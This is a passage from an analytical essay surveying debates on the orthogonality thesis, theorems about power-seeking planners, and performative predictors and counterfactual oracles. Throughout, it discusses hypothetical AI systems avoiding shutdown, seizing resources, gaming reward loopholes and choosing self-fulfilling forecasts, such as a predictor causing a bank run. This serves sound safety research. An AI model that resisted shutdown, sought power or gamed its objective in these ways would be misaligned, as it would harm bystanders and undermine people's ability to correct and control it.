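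The reply works because the popular form of internalism is about what counts as a moral judgement, and a machine can be dangerous whether or not its sentences qualify. To refute the possibility version, a critic needs to claim that any mind able to predict and explain moral facts as well as people do will be moved by them. This claim goes well beyond what most internalists hold. Yudkowsky says he knows of nobody familiar with the advanced arguments who still defends it, though he is not a neutral judge of who is familiar with them.

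Even a superintelligence that followed moral truth might be bad for people. Häggström recalls a passage in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that supposes the true morality is to maximise pleasure. Human brains produce less pleasure per kilogram than other arrangements of matter could, so the machine would have strong reasons to replace them. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and the machine uses the other hundred billion galaxies to produce pleasure.

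The philosopher Peter Railton makes a more modest objection. He takes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as a sign that people learn to respond to moral and non-moral features of a situation together. If the two kinds of learning depend on each other, systems that become very intelligent will usually become morally sensitive along the way. This is an objection to the likelihood version of the thesis, not the possibility version. Dung replies that being good at moral reasoning differs from wanting to act on it, so a superintelligence could excel at ethics and still want only paperclips. That is true, but it doesn't fully answer Railton, who is asking what usually happens when a mind learns. Evidence from humans, a single unusual species, can't settle that question for machines.

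Dung draws some evidence from reinforcement learning, where engineers can choose almost any reward and train a system to be excellent at collecting it. Game-playing systems sometimes find a loophole and move in circles indefinitely, with superhuman skill, because that scores points, even though nobody intended it. This is decent evidence that skill at a narrow task does little to limit which goals a system can have. Dung leaves open whether engineers could use just any reward to train the wide range of abilities that a superintelligence needs, and he notes that the evidence may not carry over to systems trained in other ways.

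### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the thesis in one sense of "intelligence" and reject it in another. Warnings about AI usually combine the thesis with the claim that superintelligent AI would escape human control. They argue that this claim is about *general intelligence*, the sort of mind people have but more powerful, while the orthogonality thesis is about *instrumental intelligence*, skill at reaching a goal that somebody else has set. A generally intelligent being could ask whether its goals were worth having, as people do, and might change them. If the two premises use "intelligence" in different senses, no conclusion about catastrophe follows from them.

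Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary Go program, a vastly improved descendant of AlphaGo. In the usual stories, the program realises that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose. Yet it never realises that keeping promises is better than breaking them, or that some things are more important than Go. They find it arbitrary that the program has the first two thoughts but not the last two. It has to think about more than the game to consider its off switch, and once it can do that, it is hard to see why it would not also ask whether winning matters.

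Häggström answers that the program could consider all of these thoughts. But intelligence includes rejecting false claims, so a more intelligent agent is less likely to believe, for example, that the moon is made of green cheese. How the program responds to the claim that killing all humans has "negative utility" depends on what the claim means. If it means winning fewer games of Go, it is false when the killing wouldn't change the number of wins, and a clever program will reject it. If it means breaking more of the Ten Commandments, the program may well agree, but it has no reason to care.

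There is also a reason for the line that Müller and Cannon find arbitrary. A system that ranks futures by games won has a use for any thought that might change its estimate of how to win. That clearly includes thoughts about its off switch, but it includes thoughts about the value of promises only if breaking one would make it lose games. For the reason Omohundro gave, the system would also usually resist adopting a new goal.

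The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent machine couldn't give up making paperclips once it saw that preserving ecosystems is worthier. Häggström replied that a machine which did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something better by some deeper standard. He later admitted that this argument is slightly circular, because it assumes that minds can have stable final goals. Many people don't seem to have one. If trained machines turn out to be like people in this respect, Müller and Cannon may be right that the machines will rethink their goals, though not necessarily in a direction people like.

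Müller and Cannon don't take their argument to show that AI is safe. They accept that a merely instrumental system could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly. The machine whose goal is to find a proof needs only instrumental intelligence.

### Beliefs and values that do not come apart

The *obliqueness thesis*, a rival to orthogonality, holds that a mind's goals shift as it becomes more intelligent, because a mind has no clean division between beliefs that improve and values that stay fixed. It also holds that minds don't all converge on the same goals. This places it between a strictly orthogonal view, on which a mind could become smarter without its goals changing at all, and a diagonal one, on which all minds would approach the same goals as they improved.

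In some cases, greater intelligence seems to alter an agent's goals as well as its means of achieving them. One reason is that agents express their goals in terms of what they think exists. Suppose an early machine's goal is to keep the same people alive, and it later learns how to copy minds. It now has to decide whether a copy counts as the same person, and its original goal may not settle the question. Another reason is that limited minds tend to have inconsistent preferences. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea can end up paying a little for each swap and finish with the original drink. A better reasoner would notice the inconsistency and change at least one of the preferences.

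A second argument is mathematical. An agent scores an action by multiplying probabilities by values, so moving a factor from one to the other doesn't change what the agent does. Suppose Anna thinks there is a 20% chance of rain. Taking an umbrella is worth 10 to her if it rains and 6 if it doesn't. Leaving it at home is worth 0 if it rains and 8 if it doesn't. Taking it scores 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.8 and leaving it scores 6.4, so she takes it. Ben puts the chance of rain at one in three but cares half as much about what happens in the rain, so his values for rain are 5 and 0. For him, taking the umbrella scores about 5.67 and leaving it about 5.33. Each of Ben's scores is Anna's divided by 1.2, so they always make the same choice.

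If two people make the same choices, one because she expects rain and the other because she minds getting wet, nobody could tell from the choices alone which is which. This limits what we can infer about goals from behaviour. It doesn't show that beliefs and values are the same thing, since anyone could ask both people for forecasts over a few hundred days and compare these with the weather. The argument that beliefs and values are the same is harder to answer for questions that nobody can check.

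In a comment on *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis*, the writer who proposed the obliqueness thesis gives a practical example. Rewarding a program only for beating the video game Minecraft fails in practice. Rewarding it for exploring and finding resources works much better, even though the program then learns to value things other than winning. With this training method, it is harder to get an agent that cares only about winning than one that cares about exploring.

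Defenders can reply that Yudkowsky's forms of the thesis are about all possible designs, and that failure with one training method is little evidence about the rest. This reply fully defends the possibility version, but it defends the difficulty version only by making it less relevant to engineers, who have to use the methods they have. *The orthogonality question is an engineering question* proposes dropping the philosophical question and asking, for a specific goal, whether anyone can realistically build a general intelligence that has it. That seems like the right question for a laboratory, and the answer may depend on the goal.

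### What it costs to keep goals separate

*Orthogonality is expensive* (2023) adds a reason why real systems might not keep their goals separate from their reasoning. One kind of chess program works out the consequences of each move afresh and checks them against a separate goal, so its owner can change the goal from winning to losing and it will play just as skilfully. Another kind has learned directly which moves tend to win, and picks one quickly without a search. It can ignore everything that doesn't affect winning and exploit patterns that recur in its one task, but its owner can't simply switch it to losing skilfully, because it never learned which moves would do that.

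A system that can pursue any goal must keep information that is useless for its current goal but might be useful for another, and the number of possible goals is enormous. *Orthogonality is expensive* treats this as a trade-off between doing one thing efficiently and being able to do anything. Real systems could lie anywhere between these extremes.

This is a good objection to the idea that engineers can swap a capable system's goal without any loss of efficiency, but a weak objection to the thesis as Bostrom stated it, which doesn't require any one agent to be able to change goals. A program specialised in losing at chess could be just as efficient as one specialised in winning. The inefficiency comes from the machinery for serving many goals, which matters more to people who want to build a mind with no goal at all.

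### Goals under competition

In April 2026 a critic who draws on the philosopher Nick Land fully conceded the possibility version of the thesis, but argued that a paperclip maximiser would lose to its rivals. In a world where AIs improve themselves and compete, systems that value intelligence and the power to act for their own sake will gain on systems that use them only as a means. Each time its understanding of physics changes fundamentally, a paperclip maximiser has to work out what counts as a paperclip in the new theory. Rivals that don't have to do this will spend the effort on getting smarter. On this view, enough competition turns what Omohundro called drives into final goals.

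The argument has a gap, because a machine with a silly goal might get far enough ahead to disable all its rivals, and then nothing would select against it. The critic answers that even an unchallenged ruler has to deal with new problems, police its own descendants and repair itself, and will decay if it stops improving. One of the critic's examples is the British Empire, which was inventive at its height, then stagnated and dissolved. But empires decline for many reasons, and a machine could keep improving in order to make more paperclips. The size of the extra burden is an empirical question, and nobody has measured it. If it is small, a slight early lead would outweigh it.

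Neither outcome would reassure anyone who fears a machine that values a proof. A system that valued only greater intelligence would want computing hardware at least as much, and the critic says it might be indifferent to whether people survive.

### Values as a filter on the world

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) is the most thorough attack on the thesis. It traces values to the needs of living things, which have to keep rebuilding themselves or die. Natural selection gave organisms internal signals that stand in for selection itself, so that an animal spits out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it. These signals also direct attention. An animal sees dangers and opportunities straight away and ignores most of the rest, rather than surveying its surroundings neutrally and then deciding what matters.

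Heylighen argues that every intelligence needs such a filter because there is too much to consider. With about 30 possible moves at each turn and 60 turns in a game, chess allows 30<sup>60</sup>, or about 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, sequences of moves, more than the number of particles in the universe. Outside a game, the possibilities are unlimited. A machine that judged every plan only by its final number of paperclips would never finish its calculations. A plan to remove all obstacles to paperclip production would be even harder to evaluate, since the obstacles include termites, rust, power cuts and every living person. He concludes that a powerful agent with a single rigid goal is too implausible to fear.

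Heylighen is right that no real system can examine everything, but his conclusion doesn't follow. Chess programs beat the best human players without examining 10<sup>88</sup> sequences. They estimate how promising each position is and search mainly from the promising ones. These estimates are values in Heylighen's sense, but they have no moral content. A paperclip maximiser would need similar estimates for factories, markets and people, and it could learn them from what had produced paperclips before. It wouldn't have to list every obstacle in advance, any more than a builder does. The argument shows that intelligence needs many intermediate judgements about what deserves attention, but not that these must be judgements people would share.

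Heylighen argues that language models learn their filter from human writing, and so absorb human values along with human knowledge. A model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will choose something like "morally wrong", because that is what people write. For the same reason, he argues, it would never propose human flesh as a raw material for paperclips. This plausibly explains a model's usual answers, but the same writing is full of murderers and swindlers, and the model learned to predict their words too. Heylighen also thinks models need guardrails against criminals who ask for their help, and worries that a model might find material to blackmail a user's boss in order to save the user's job. If he is right, a model's knowledge can serve ends that conflict with the values it absorbed.

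Heylighen doesn't rule out dangerous AI either. He expects that if machines began to copy themselves independently, selection would give them interests of their own, such as a need for electricity that people also want.

*Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis* claims to refute the thesis outright by arguing that intelligence depends on embodiment. Its example is AIXI, whose definition depends on a reference machine that interprets its programs. Changing this machine can make AIXI perform arbitrarily well or badly. This is awkward for Armstrong, who uses AIXI as his model of an agent that can pursue any goal. But it shows only that an agent's intelligence depends on the machine it runs on. To refute the thesis, one would also have to show that for some goals no suitable machine exists.

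| Critic | Version under attack | Does bare possibility survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realists who think moral knowledge moves any mind | Possibility | No |
| Railton | Likelihood | Yes |
| Müller and Cannon | Possibility, for general intelligence | Only for instrumental intelligence |
| The obliqueness thesis | Difficulty | Mostly, with doubts about some goals |
| *Orthogonality is expensive* | Difficulty, for designs with replaceable goals | Yes |
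| The argument from competition | Difficulty and likelihood | Yes |
| Heylighen | Possibility, for powerful single-goal agents in the real world | No |
| *Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis* | Possibility | No |

### Why critics of orthogonality may also reject separation

Doubts about the orthogonality thesis often don't support the hope for safe thinking machines, and an argument of Armstrong's shows why. He imagines an oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world, such as what would follow from a certain policy. He then connects it to an AI of ordinary human ability whose goal is to make paperclips. This second AI uses the oracle to predict how many paperclips each possible action would produce, then takes the action that would produce the most. Together the two form a superintelligent paperclip maximiser.

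In the scoring formula, the oracle supplies P(o | a) and the ordinary AI supplies U(o). The formula works for whatever U the ordinary AI has, so if an oracle is possible, superintelligent agents with almost any goal are possible too. LawZero's proposed predictor is close to the oracle Armstrong had in mind, so anyone who believes a very powerful predictor of this kind is possible should accept at least the possibility version of the thesis.

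The argument is limited because the ordinary AI has to think of the actions to ask about, and there are far too many to try them all. A predictor that only judges the plans people give it could be extremely useful without making the ordinary AI superintelligent. Someone can therefore consistently believe that such a predictor is possible and doubt the thesis, but this gets harder as the predictor gets better at suggesting which questions to ask.

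The critics' reasons also tend to count against separating thinking from goals. If moral knowledge motivated every mind that had it, a predictor that understood ethics would acquire a motive and no longer be disinterested. Dung's distinction between moral understanding and moral motivation answers this objection for LawZero's predictor just as it does for the paperclip maximiser. If full generality takes a lot of resources, a predictor meant to answer anyone's questions about anything would need a great deal of them, because it has no goal to help it decide which information it can safely ignore. It would also be at a disadvantage in competition, since it would not try to gain resources and its rivals might.

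Obliqueness raises the more worrying possibility that what look like beliefs might contain hidden preferences. The X-ray program, for example, leans towards "tumour" even though it has no separate list of goals. Builders can find and correct such a lean where they know the right answers. This would be much harder for forecasts of events that have never happened, which are the ones people would most want from a superintelligent predictor. Defenders of obliqueness also warn that searching through a huge number of possible programs might produce one with aims of its own, even if the designers had put beliefs and values in separate components.

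Heylighen most directly rejects the idea that thinking can be separated from goals. He thinks a machine that tried to build a value-neutral model of its surroundings before deciding what mattered would be overwhelmed by detail. But by his own description, a language model learns to attend to the earlier words that improve its predictions. This selects what is relevant by how much it improves accuracy about the text, so it could in principle guide a predictor's attention without making it prefer one future to another. Dung mentions a related claim by another philosopher, that systems trained purely on correct answers can't have goals.

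Some critics of the orthogonality thesis don't deny that thinking can be separated from goals. Müller and Cannon ask whether a superintelligence without any motivation is possible, and whether it would be dangerous, and leave both questions open. Railton's point about how people learn morality could be true of humans and false of a predictor that never has to live among others. The critics who matter most for separation think that learning itself requires values, and the force of their objection depends on which values it requires. A preference for informative evidence over noise might be enough to make a good learner. If learning also requires caring how the world turns out, as it seems to in animals, a predictor that doesn't care will stop improving at some point, and its builders will be tempted to make it care.

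## What theorems show about planners and predictors

The story of the proof machine is about one system with one goal. Instrumental convergence is a wider claim about machines with many different goals, and researchers have tried to prove it by calculating how many possible goals favour a given action. Their theorems are about *planners*, agents that work out which actions would score best. Other theorems show that *predictors*, systems that only make forecasts, can sometimes score better by changing the events they forecast.

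### Counting the goals that favour staying on

The best-known theorem about planners comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They use a Markov decision process, the same kind of model as Russell's coffee robot, but don't fix the rewards. They consider every way of assigning rewards to the possible situations and ask how often a particular action is part of the best plan.

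Suppose a machine can either end its run now, which leaves the world in outcome S permanently, or keep running and later choose whichever of three other outcomes, A, B or C, it ranks highest. We don't know its goal, so we draw a reward for each of the four outcomes independently from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to have the highest reward. Ending the run is best only if S has the highest reward, so continuing is best with probability 3/4. If continuing left 99 outcomes available, the probability would be 99/100.

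The theorem doesn't need random draws. Take any fixed list of rewards, such as 4 for S and 3, 2 and 1 for A, B and C. There are 24 ways to assign these rewards to the outcomes. S gets the 4 in six of them, and in the other 18 the machine does better by staying on. Turner and colleagues prove that when a fork's branches don't rejoin, and the options on one branch include a relabelled copy of the options on the other, at least as many assignments favour the branch with more options as favour the branch with fewer. This is because swapping the labels turns any assignment that favours the branch with fewer options into one that favours the branch with more.

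*Power* here means the average, over possible goals, of the best score a machine could reach from its current situation, leaving out the reward for that situation, which it can no longer change. If each reward is drawn independently and evenly between 0 and 1, a machine stuck in S has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A machine that can still choose among A, B and C has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

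The best plan does not always seek power. Turner and colleagues describe a junction where one road keeps three final outcomes within reach, while the other keeps only two but reaches them more directly. The first road gives more power, 3/4 against 2/3, but it is the best choice for only a third of goals, because for the rest it is a longer route.

Shutdown is a clearer case because a machine can't leave it. In the video game Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost is stuck on one frozen screen, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other situations. Turner and colleagues kept the game's rules but varied the scoring. Under most scoring systems, a player that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future avoids the ghosts, even though most of those systems look nothing like the real one. This tendency disappears for a player that cares only about its next step, because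 it has no use for later options.

Turner and colleagues warn that trained systems are rarely optimal, that in most real tasks the system can't observe all the relevant facts, and that their results don't prove that a superintelligence would seek power. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the theorem matters because it shows that gaining power can be the best plan even under an objective that gives power no value in itself. This answers the objection that the worry comes only from imagining machines as human.

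### What a count of goals can predict

The share of goals that favour an outcome isn't the share of machines that would pursue it, because people don't choose a machine's goal at random. The philosopher Thorstad (2026) makes this point in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* with a variation he calls Dreamland. Engineers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, where the machine can do things like count sheep but can never leave. If they replace S in the example above with nine such states, nine of the twelve outcomes are in Dreamland, so three quarters of goals favour going there.

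The 3/4 figure depends on how finely someone has divided up the outcomes, which is a strong objection to using it as a forecast. If the count with sheep included is a good guide to behaviour, engineers can solve the shutdown problem by adding sheep. If it is a poor guide because any sensible machine would treat the nine states as much the same, the original count was no better. The objection doesn't affect Russell's calculation, in which the robot gets no reward for sheep and does better if it can still fetch the coffee.

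Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about an actual agent by reshuffling its goals. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone could swap the two numbers on paper, but it isn't mere luck that he doesn't have the swapped values. Adding blackmail and murder to the list would greatly increase the number of reshufflings that favour crime, without making him any more likely to commit a crime. A system that learns its values in a reasonably good training environment might be in a similar position. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but they think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. The theorem can't settle this disagreement, because it doesn't model training.

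A tendency to avoid shutdown also doesn't imply a tendency to take over the world. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Turner and colleagues suggest, but only as a conjecture, that optimal planners would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

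In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants the assumption Thorstad attacks and imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are a random sample. What she would probably do depends on what those desires are about. In Gallow's model, they are about complete ways the world could be, including what Sia herself does. Suppose she can either keep calculating digits of pi or take a break to turn people's atoms into something more useful. She might care about the digits, which could favour the break, but she might also care about not taking a break. Gallow proves that in any one-off decision, random desires are exactly as likely to favour the first of two acts as the second.

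Gallow still finds some biases. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, because a gamble averages over many outcomes and so is rarely the best option. She will often protect her desires from change. She also tends to prefer choices that lead to more choices. In one of Gallow's examples, she can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. If there are ten prizes, nine of her ten plans begin with waiting. The example with S, A, B and C works the same way. Given any two plans, each is equally likely to be the better one, but three of the four plans begin with staying on.

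This bias differs from a drive to survive. Suppose Sia can either end the game alive or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If she plays and survives, she gets the same choice again. Playing leads to more choices, so if Sia's desires are random, she will probably play. Gallow finds no general bias towards resources, technology or self-improvement, and concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis is "mostly false".

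His argument is convincing against anyone who predicts disaster while claiming to know nothing about a machine's goals. But a random desire about complete histories is a strange thing to call a goal. The proof machine's goal depends on almost nothing in a history except whether the proof exists, so seizing other people's computers scores higher whenever it makes a proof more likely, whatever a randomly chosen Sia would prefer. The case for predicting disaster is stronger here because we know the goal and it is so narrow.

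### Why power has no complete ranking

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to identify what is true in the convergence thesis while assuming little about goals or situations. He measures power by the range of *lotteries* available to an agent, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. If one position offers every lottery that another does and some more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first position. If that position extends the range in every direction, as money or computing power might, practically every agent that isn't indifferent to everything will choose it and would accept a small enough risk to get it.

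Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of power can predict such choices in every case. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets an agent rule out any one outcome, leaving a one-third chance of each of the others. A second position lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of one half, leaving one sixth for each of the others. An agent that is easy to please gives a value of 0 to one outcome and 1 to the other three, so its expected value is 1 in the first position and 5/6 in the second. An agent that is hard to please gives 1 to one outcome and 0 to the others, so its expected value is 1/3 in the first position and 1/2 in the second. The two agents prefer different positions, so neither position is more powerful for both.

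The proof machine is hard to please in this sense if few of the outcomes within its reach contain a correct proof. It would then want the ability to bring about those outcomes, which is a more specific prediction than that it would want power in general. Tarsney thinks the general prediction becomes more reliable for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome suits almost any goal. The prediction may not be very informative in a world of many competing agents. He also points out that one agent's power need not come at another's expense. For example, if each person in a group of friends would accept any pizza topping another chose, they all have absolute power over the choice of topping.

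### What happens to things an objective leaves out

Premise 5 of the argument about the proof machine was that its score doesn't count what happens to bystanders. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove what follows from such an omission in a simple model. People care about several features of the world, which all compete for limited resources, but the machine's objective includes only some of them. If the machine raises its objective as high as it can and settles there, every omitted feature falls to its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the machine could still take resources from it to raise its score.

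One example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about the sum of four quantities: advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of these quantities can't add up to more than 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure, so the designers put only those two in the objective.

Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each and the other two features at 7 each, for a total of 16, and that no feature can fall below 0. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total can rise to 20, when all four are at 5, and the designers would have been pleased with the system up to that point. If the system keeps going, it ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two at 0, and the total falls to about 14.1.

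A total of 14.1 isn't a catastrophe. To produce one, the neglected features must be able to fall much further. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives conditions under which the total can fall below any given level. People must not be able to make up for the loss with unlimited amounts of something else. The machine must always gain from having more of the features in its objective, and all the features must draw on the same limited resources. The objective must also stay fixed while the machine optimises it completely. These conditions are demanding, and engineers can often prevent one of them from holding. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can benefit if they keep revising the objective as circumstances change. This supports LeCun's hope of correcting mistakes as they appear, though in their model the machine never resists a revision.

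Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar result in a different way. They assume the objective is a fixed score for outcomes that contains only limited information about what people want. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable optimiser brings about worse outcomes than a useless machine would. Random behaviour is safe because doing great damage takes skill. In their example, if a program that writes code for an energy grid acted at random, the operators would hardly ever accept its changes. They also prove that limiting the machine's ability by the right amount gives good outcomes, much as the recommendation system did well until it optimised too far.

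Adding a means to the objective can be as harmful as leaving something out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers a system whose designers mistakenly give a small reward for a useful intermediate step. Suppose reaching the real goal gives a reward of 100 but is followed by about a thousand time steps with no reward, while waiting at the intermediate step gives 5 per time step. Pursuing the goal averages only about 0.1 per time step, so the system waits forever. Developers might make this mistake by rewarding a theorem-prover for obtaining more computing time, which would turn an instrumental goal into a final one.

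### Objectives that score only answers

The theorems about planners all assume an objective that scores what happens in the world. Marklund and colleagues call such objectives *consequentialist* and contrast them with objectives that score the machine's actions directly, as when engineers train a system to imitate people. Many cognitive objectives can take either form. For example, a machine might get a point if its answer matches a fixed answer key, or it might get a point if the world ends up containing a correct answer.

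If the machine is scored only on whether its answer matches the answer key, Turner's theorem implies almost nothing about what happens afterwards. Suppose the machine has submitted its answer and the four outcomes S, A, B and C are still possible. All four receive the same score because the answer is the same in each. Reshuffling four equal scores changes nothing, so every action is as good as any other. The machine therefore has no reason to end its run or to prevent anyone else from ending it.

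Small changes to the scoring can give the machine a reason to avoid shutdown again. If a missing answer counts as 0 and the machine can act to prevent an interruption, it has the same reason as the coffee robot to stay on until it has answered. If it tries to maximise the number of correct answers over its lifetime, shutdown lowers its total by removing every correct answer it would have given later. An engineer who wants the harmless version therefore has to check what the score counts, over what period, and which actions the system can choose from.

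Restricting the system to answering questions removes most of the dangerous actions, but its answers can still affect the world. This does no harm when the question has a fixed answer, as in mathematics. But when the question is about the future and people act on the system's answer, giving that answer can change which answer is correct.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Perdomo and colleagues formalized this problem in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is *performative* if people's reactions to it affect the predicted outcome. For example, when a traffic app predicts that a road will be clear, drivers take that road and it fills up.

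Suppose a widely trusted system publishes the probability that a bank will suffer a run, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money. If the forecast is below 0.5, most people stay calm and a run happens with probability 0.05. If it is above 0.5, they panic and the probability is 0.99. Forecasts of 0.05 and 0.99 are both accurate, because publishing either one makes that the probability of a run.

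Engineers often score forecasts by *log loss*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what actually happened. Lower is better. For a forecast *f* when the true probability of a run is *p*, the expected loss is

L = −p ln f − (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

A forecast of 0.05 has an expected loss of about 0.199. A forecast of 0.99 has a lower expected loss, about 0.056, because the outcome is nearly certain in a panic. A system that chose forecasts to minimize expected loss would publish 0.99 and cause the run, without lying or wanting to harm anyone.

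Log loss is a *proper* scoring rule, which *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) defines as one that gives a forecaster the best expected score for reporting the correct probabilities. This definition applies to events whose probability doesn't depend on the forecast. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) explains that when the forecast changes the probability, a proper rule also rewards the forecaster for making the outcome's probability more extreme.

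Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two ways a forecast can be good. A forecast is *performatively stable* if no other forecast would do better on the outcomes that this one produces. It is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest loss when each forecast is scored on the outcomes it would itself produce. In the bank example, 0.05 and 0.99 are both stable, but only 0.99 is optimal. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs problems where the only stable forecast has the highest loss of all.

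According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), optimality is usually what people who deploy a predictor ultimately want. In the bank example, depositors should fear it, because the loss measures only how well the forecast fits the outcome, not whether a run is bad. The loss leaves out the depositors, just as the recommendation system's objective left out the community.

An auditor who only compared the system's forecasts with what happened would not discover that its warnings cause runs, because runs would follow 99% of the warnings that gave a probability of 0.99. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows more generally how to find predictors that shape outcomes but whose forecasts no efficient test can tell apart from the truth. To discover that the warnings cause the runs, the auditor would have to withhold some of them and see what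 happened.

### Which kinds of training reward the run

Training a system with a score doesn't automatically make it choose forecasts for their scores. Suppose engineers train it on a fixed record of past years in which runs happened 5% of the time. On that record, a forecast of 0.99 has an average loss of about 4.38, compared with 0.199 for a forecast of 0.05, so training pushes the forecast towards 0.05. The panic that a forecast of 0.99 would have caused doesn't affect the loss, because the record stays the same whatever the system forecasts. Advocates of pure predictors want this property, which is called consequence invariance.

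Training on live outcomes can work differently, depending on how the engineers use them.

| Training method | Forecast it favours in the bank example |
|---|---|
| Fit a fixed record with 5% runs | 0.05 |
| Publish a forecast, then refit to the new outcomes as if they were fixed | 0.05 or 0.99, depending on the starting point |
| Reward the scores that published forecasts earn | 0.99 |

With repeated refitting, a system that starts with a forecast of 0.3 moves to 0.05, because runs then happen 5% of the time, and it stays there. A system that starts at 0.6 moves to 0.99 and stays there. Refitting never compares these two outcomes, so it doesn't reward moving from 0.05 to 0.99. With value-reinforcement, the system sometimes tries forecasts above 0.5, which can lead to a lower loss, and it learns to repeat them.

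Refitting can still end in panic by chance. Suppose the system's forecast is the proportion of the last five periods that had a run. In calm times, three or more of the five will have runs about 0.1% of the time, which pushes the next forecast above 0.5 and starts the panic. Calm returns only if two or fewer of the five have runs, and when each run has a probability of 0.99, that happens about 0.001% of the time. Over a long enough period, the system would therefore be in panic most of the time, although nothing in it prefers panic. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that most earlier results about refitting assume that a small change in the predictor changes the outcomes only a little. Sudden jumps like the one at 0.5 are common in practice, because people often act only when a forecast crosses some threshold.

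*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger et al., 2020) studies the wider problem. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change that a learning system causes in its own data, as when a news feed alters which readers it has or what they like. The paper calls an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve the system's performance, *revealed* if the system would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if the system actually behaves that way. Once the bank forecasts are public, the incentive to cause panic is present, but a training algorithm that ignores a forecast's later effects can keep it from being revealed.

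The incentive may come back through a step that people don't usually think of as training. *Joint Scoring Rules* points out that powerful models might come from methods other than the usual small adjustments to a network's connections. For example, a company might train twenty predictors on past records, publish forecasts from all of them in different cities, and keep the ones with the best scores. If some happen to give alarming forecasts that help cause what they predict, the company will select those. Its choice then depends on the forecasts' effects, even though each predictor learned from fixed data.

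A weak system may behave well in a test only because it has failed to find the behaviour that the incentive rewards, so good behaviour doesn't show that the incentive is hidden. Krueger and colleagues therefore use what they call unit tests, environments simple enough that they can be confident a system will pursue any incentive its training reveals. These test the training method rather than the finished model, so engineers can find a problem before they apply the method to a more capable system.

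Training on fixed data also doesn't determine what the finished system will pursue. A system that only reports probabilities and one that has the goal of making its forecasts come true could score equally well on a record that neither can change. Hubinger's two maze-runners are similarly indistinguishable while every door is red. The mathematics shows that fixed-data training doesn't directly reward the second system for causing a run, but it doesn't show that training will produce the first system.

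### Oracles whose answers nobody reads

Armstrong's *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) proposes a way to remove a system's incentive to influence people with its answers, even when it learns from live outcomes. A *counterfactual oracle* writes down an answer, and a separate mechanism occasionally erases it before anyone reads it. The oracle gets a reward only when its answer is erased. An unread answer can't influence anyone, so the oracle's best strategy is to predict what would happen if nobody read the answer.

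Suppose a run has a probability of 0.10 when there is no forecast. The oracle maximises its reward by answering 0.10, however the public would react to it. It would gain no reward by causing a panic, because its answer can cause one only if people read it, and the oracle is not rewarded when they do. In this example the answer also does some good, because 0.10 is below 0.5 and so the probability of a run falls to 0.05 when people read it.

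But the oracle can still cause harm without any incentive to do so. If the bank were weaker and a run had a probability of 0.60 without a forecast, the oracle would answer 0.60. Publishing that answer would start the panic and raise the probability to 0.99. The oracle would never report the 0.99, because it predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. The design ensures that the oracle doesn't choose its answer for the effect, but the people who decide whether to publish still have to consider the effect.

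Sometimes the right question is what would happen if nobody read the answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that someone who asks about future risks wants self-defeating predictions, since the purpose of the warning is to prevent the disaster. It also describes a variant that erases answers only in the model the system uses for planning, so nobody has to throw away real answers. This is more convenient, but it relies on the system using the planning model its designers intended.

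Armstrong's paper also describes a *low-bandwidth oracle*, which can only choose from a short list of answers that its designers have approved. It can't invent a manipulative message, but it could still choose an answer for its effect if its reward depended on that. Armstrong says that both designs need episodic tasks, so that the oracle gains nothing from influencing later questions, and that people who use several oracles must take extra precautions. In October 2026, *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* still listed performativity among the fundamental problems with oracles.

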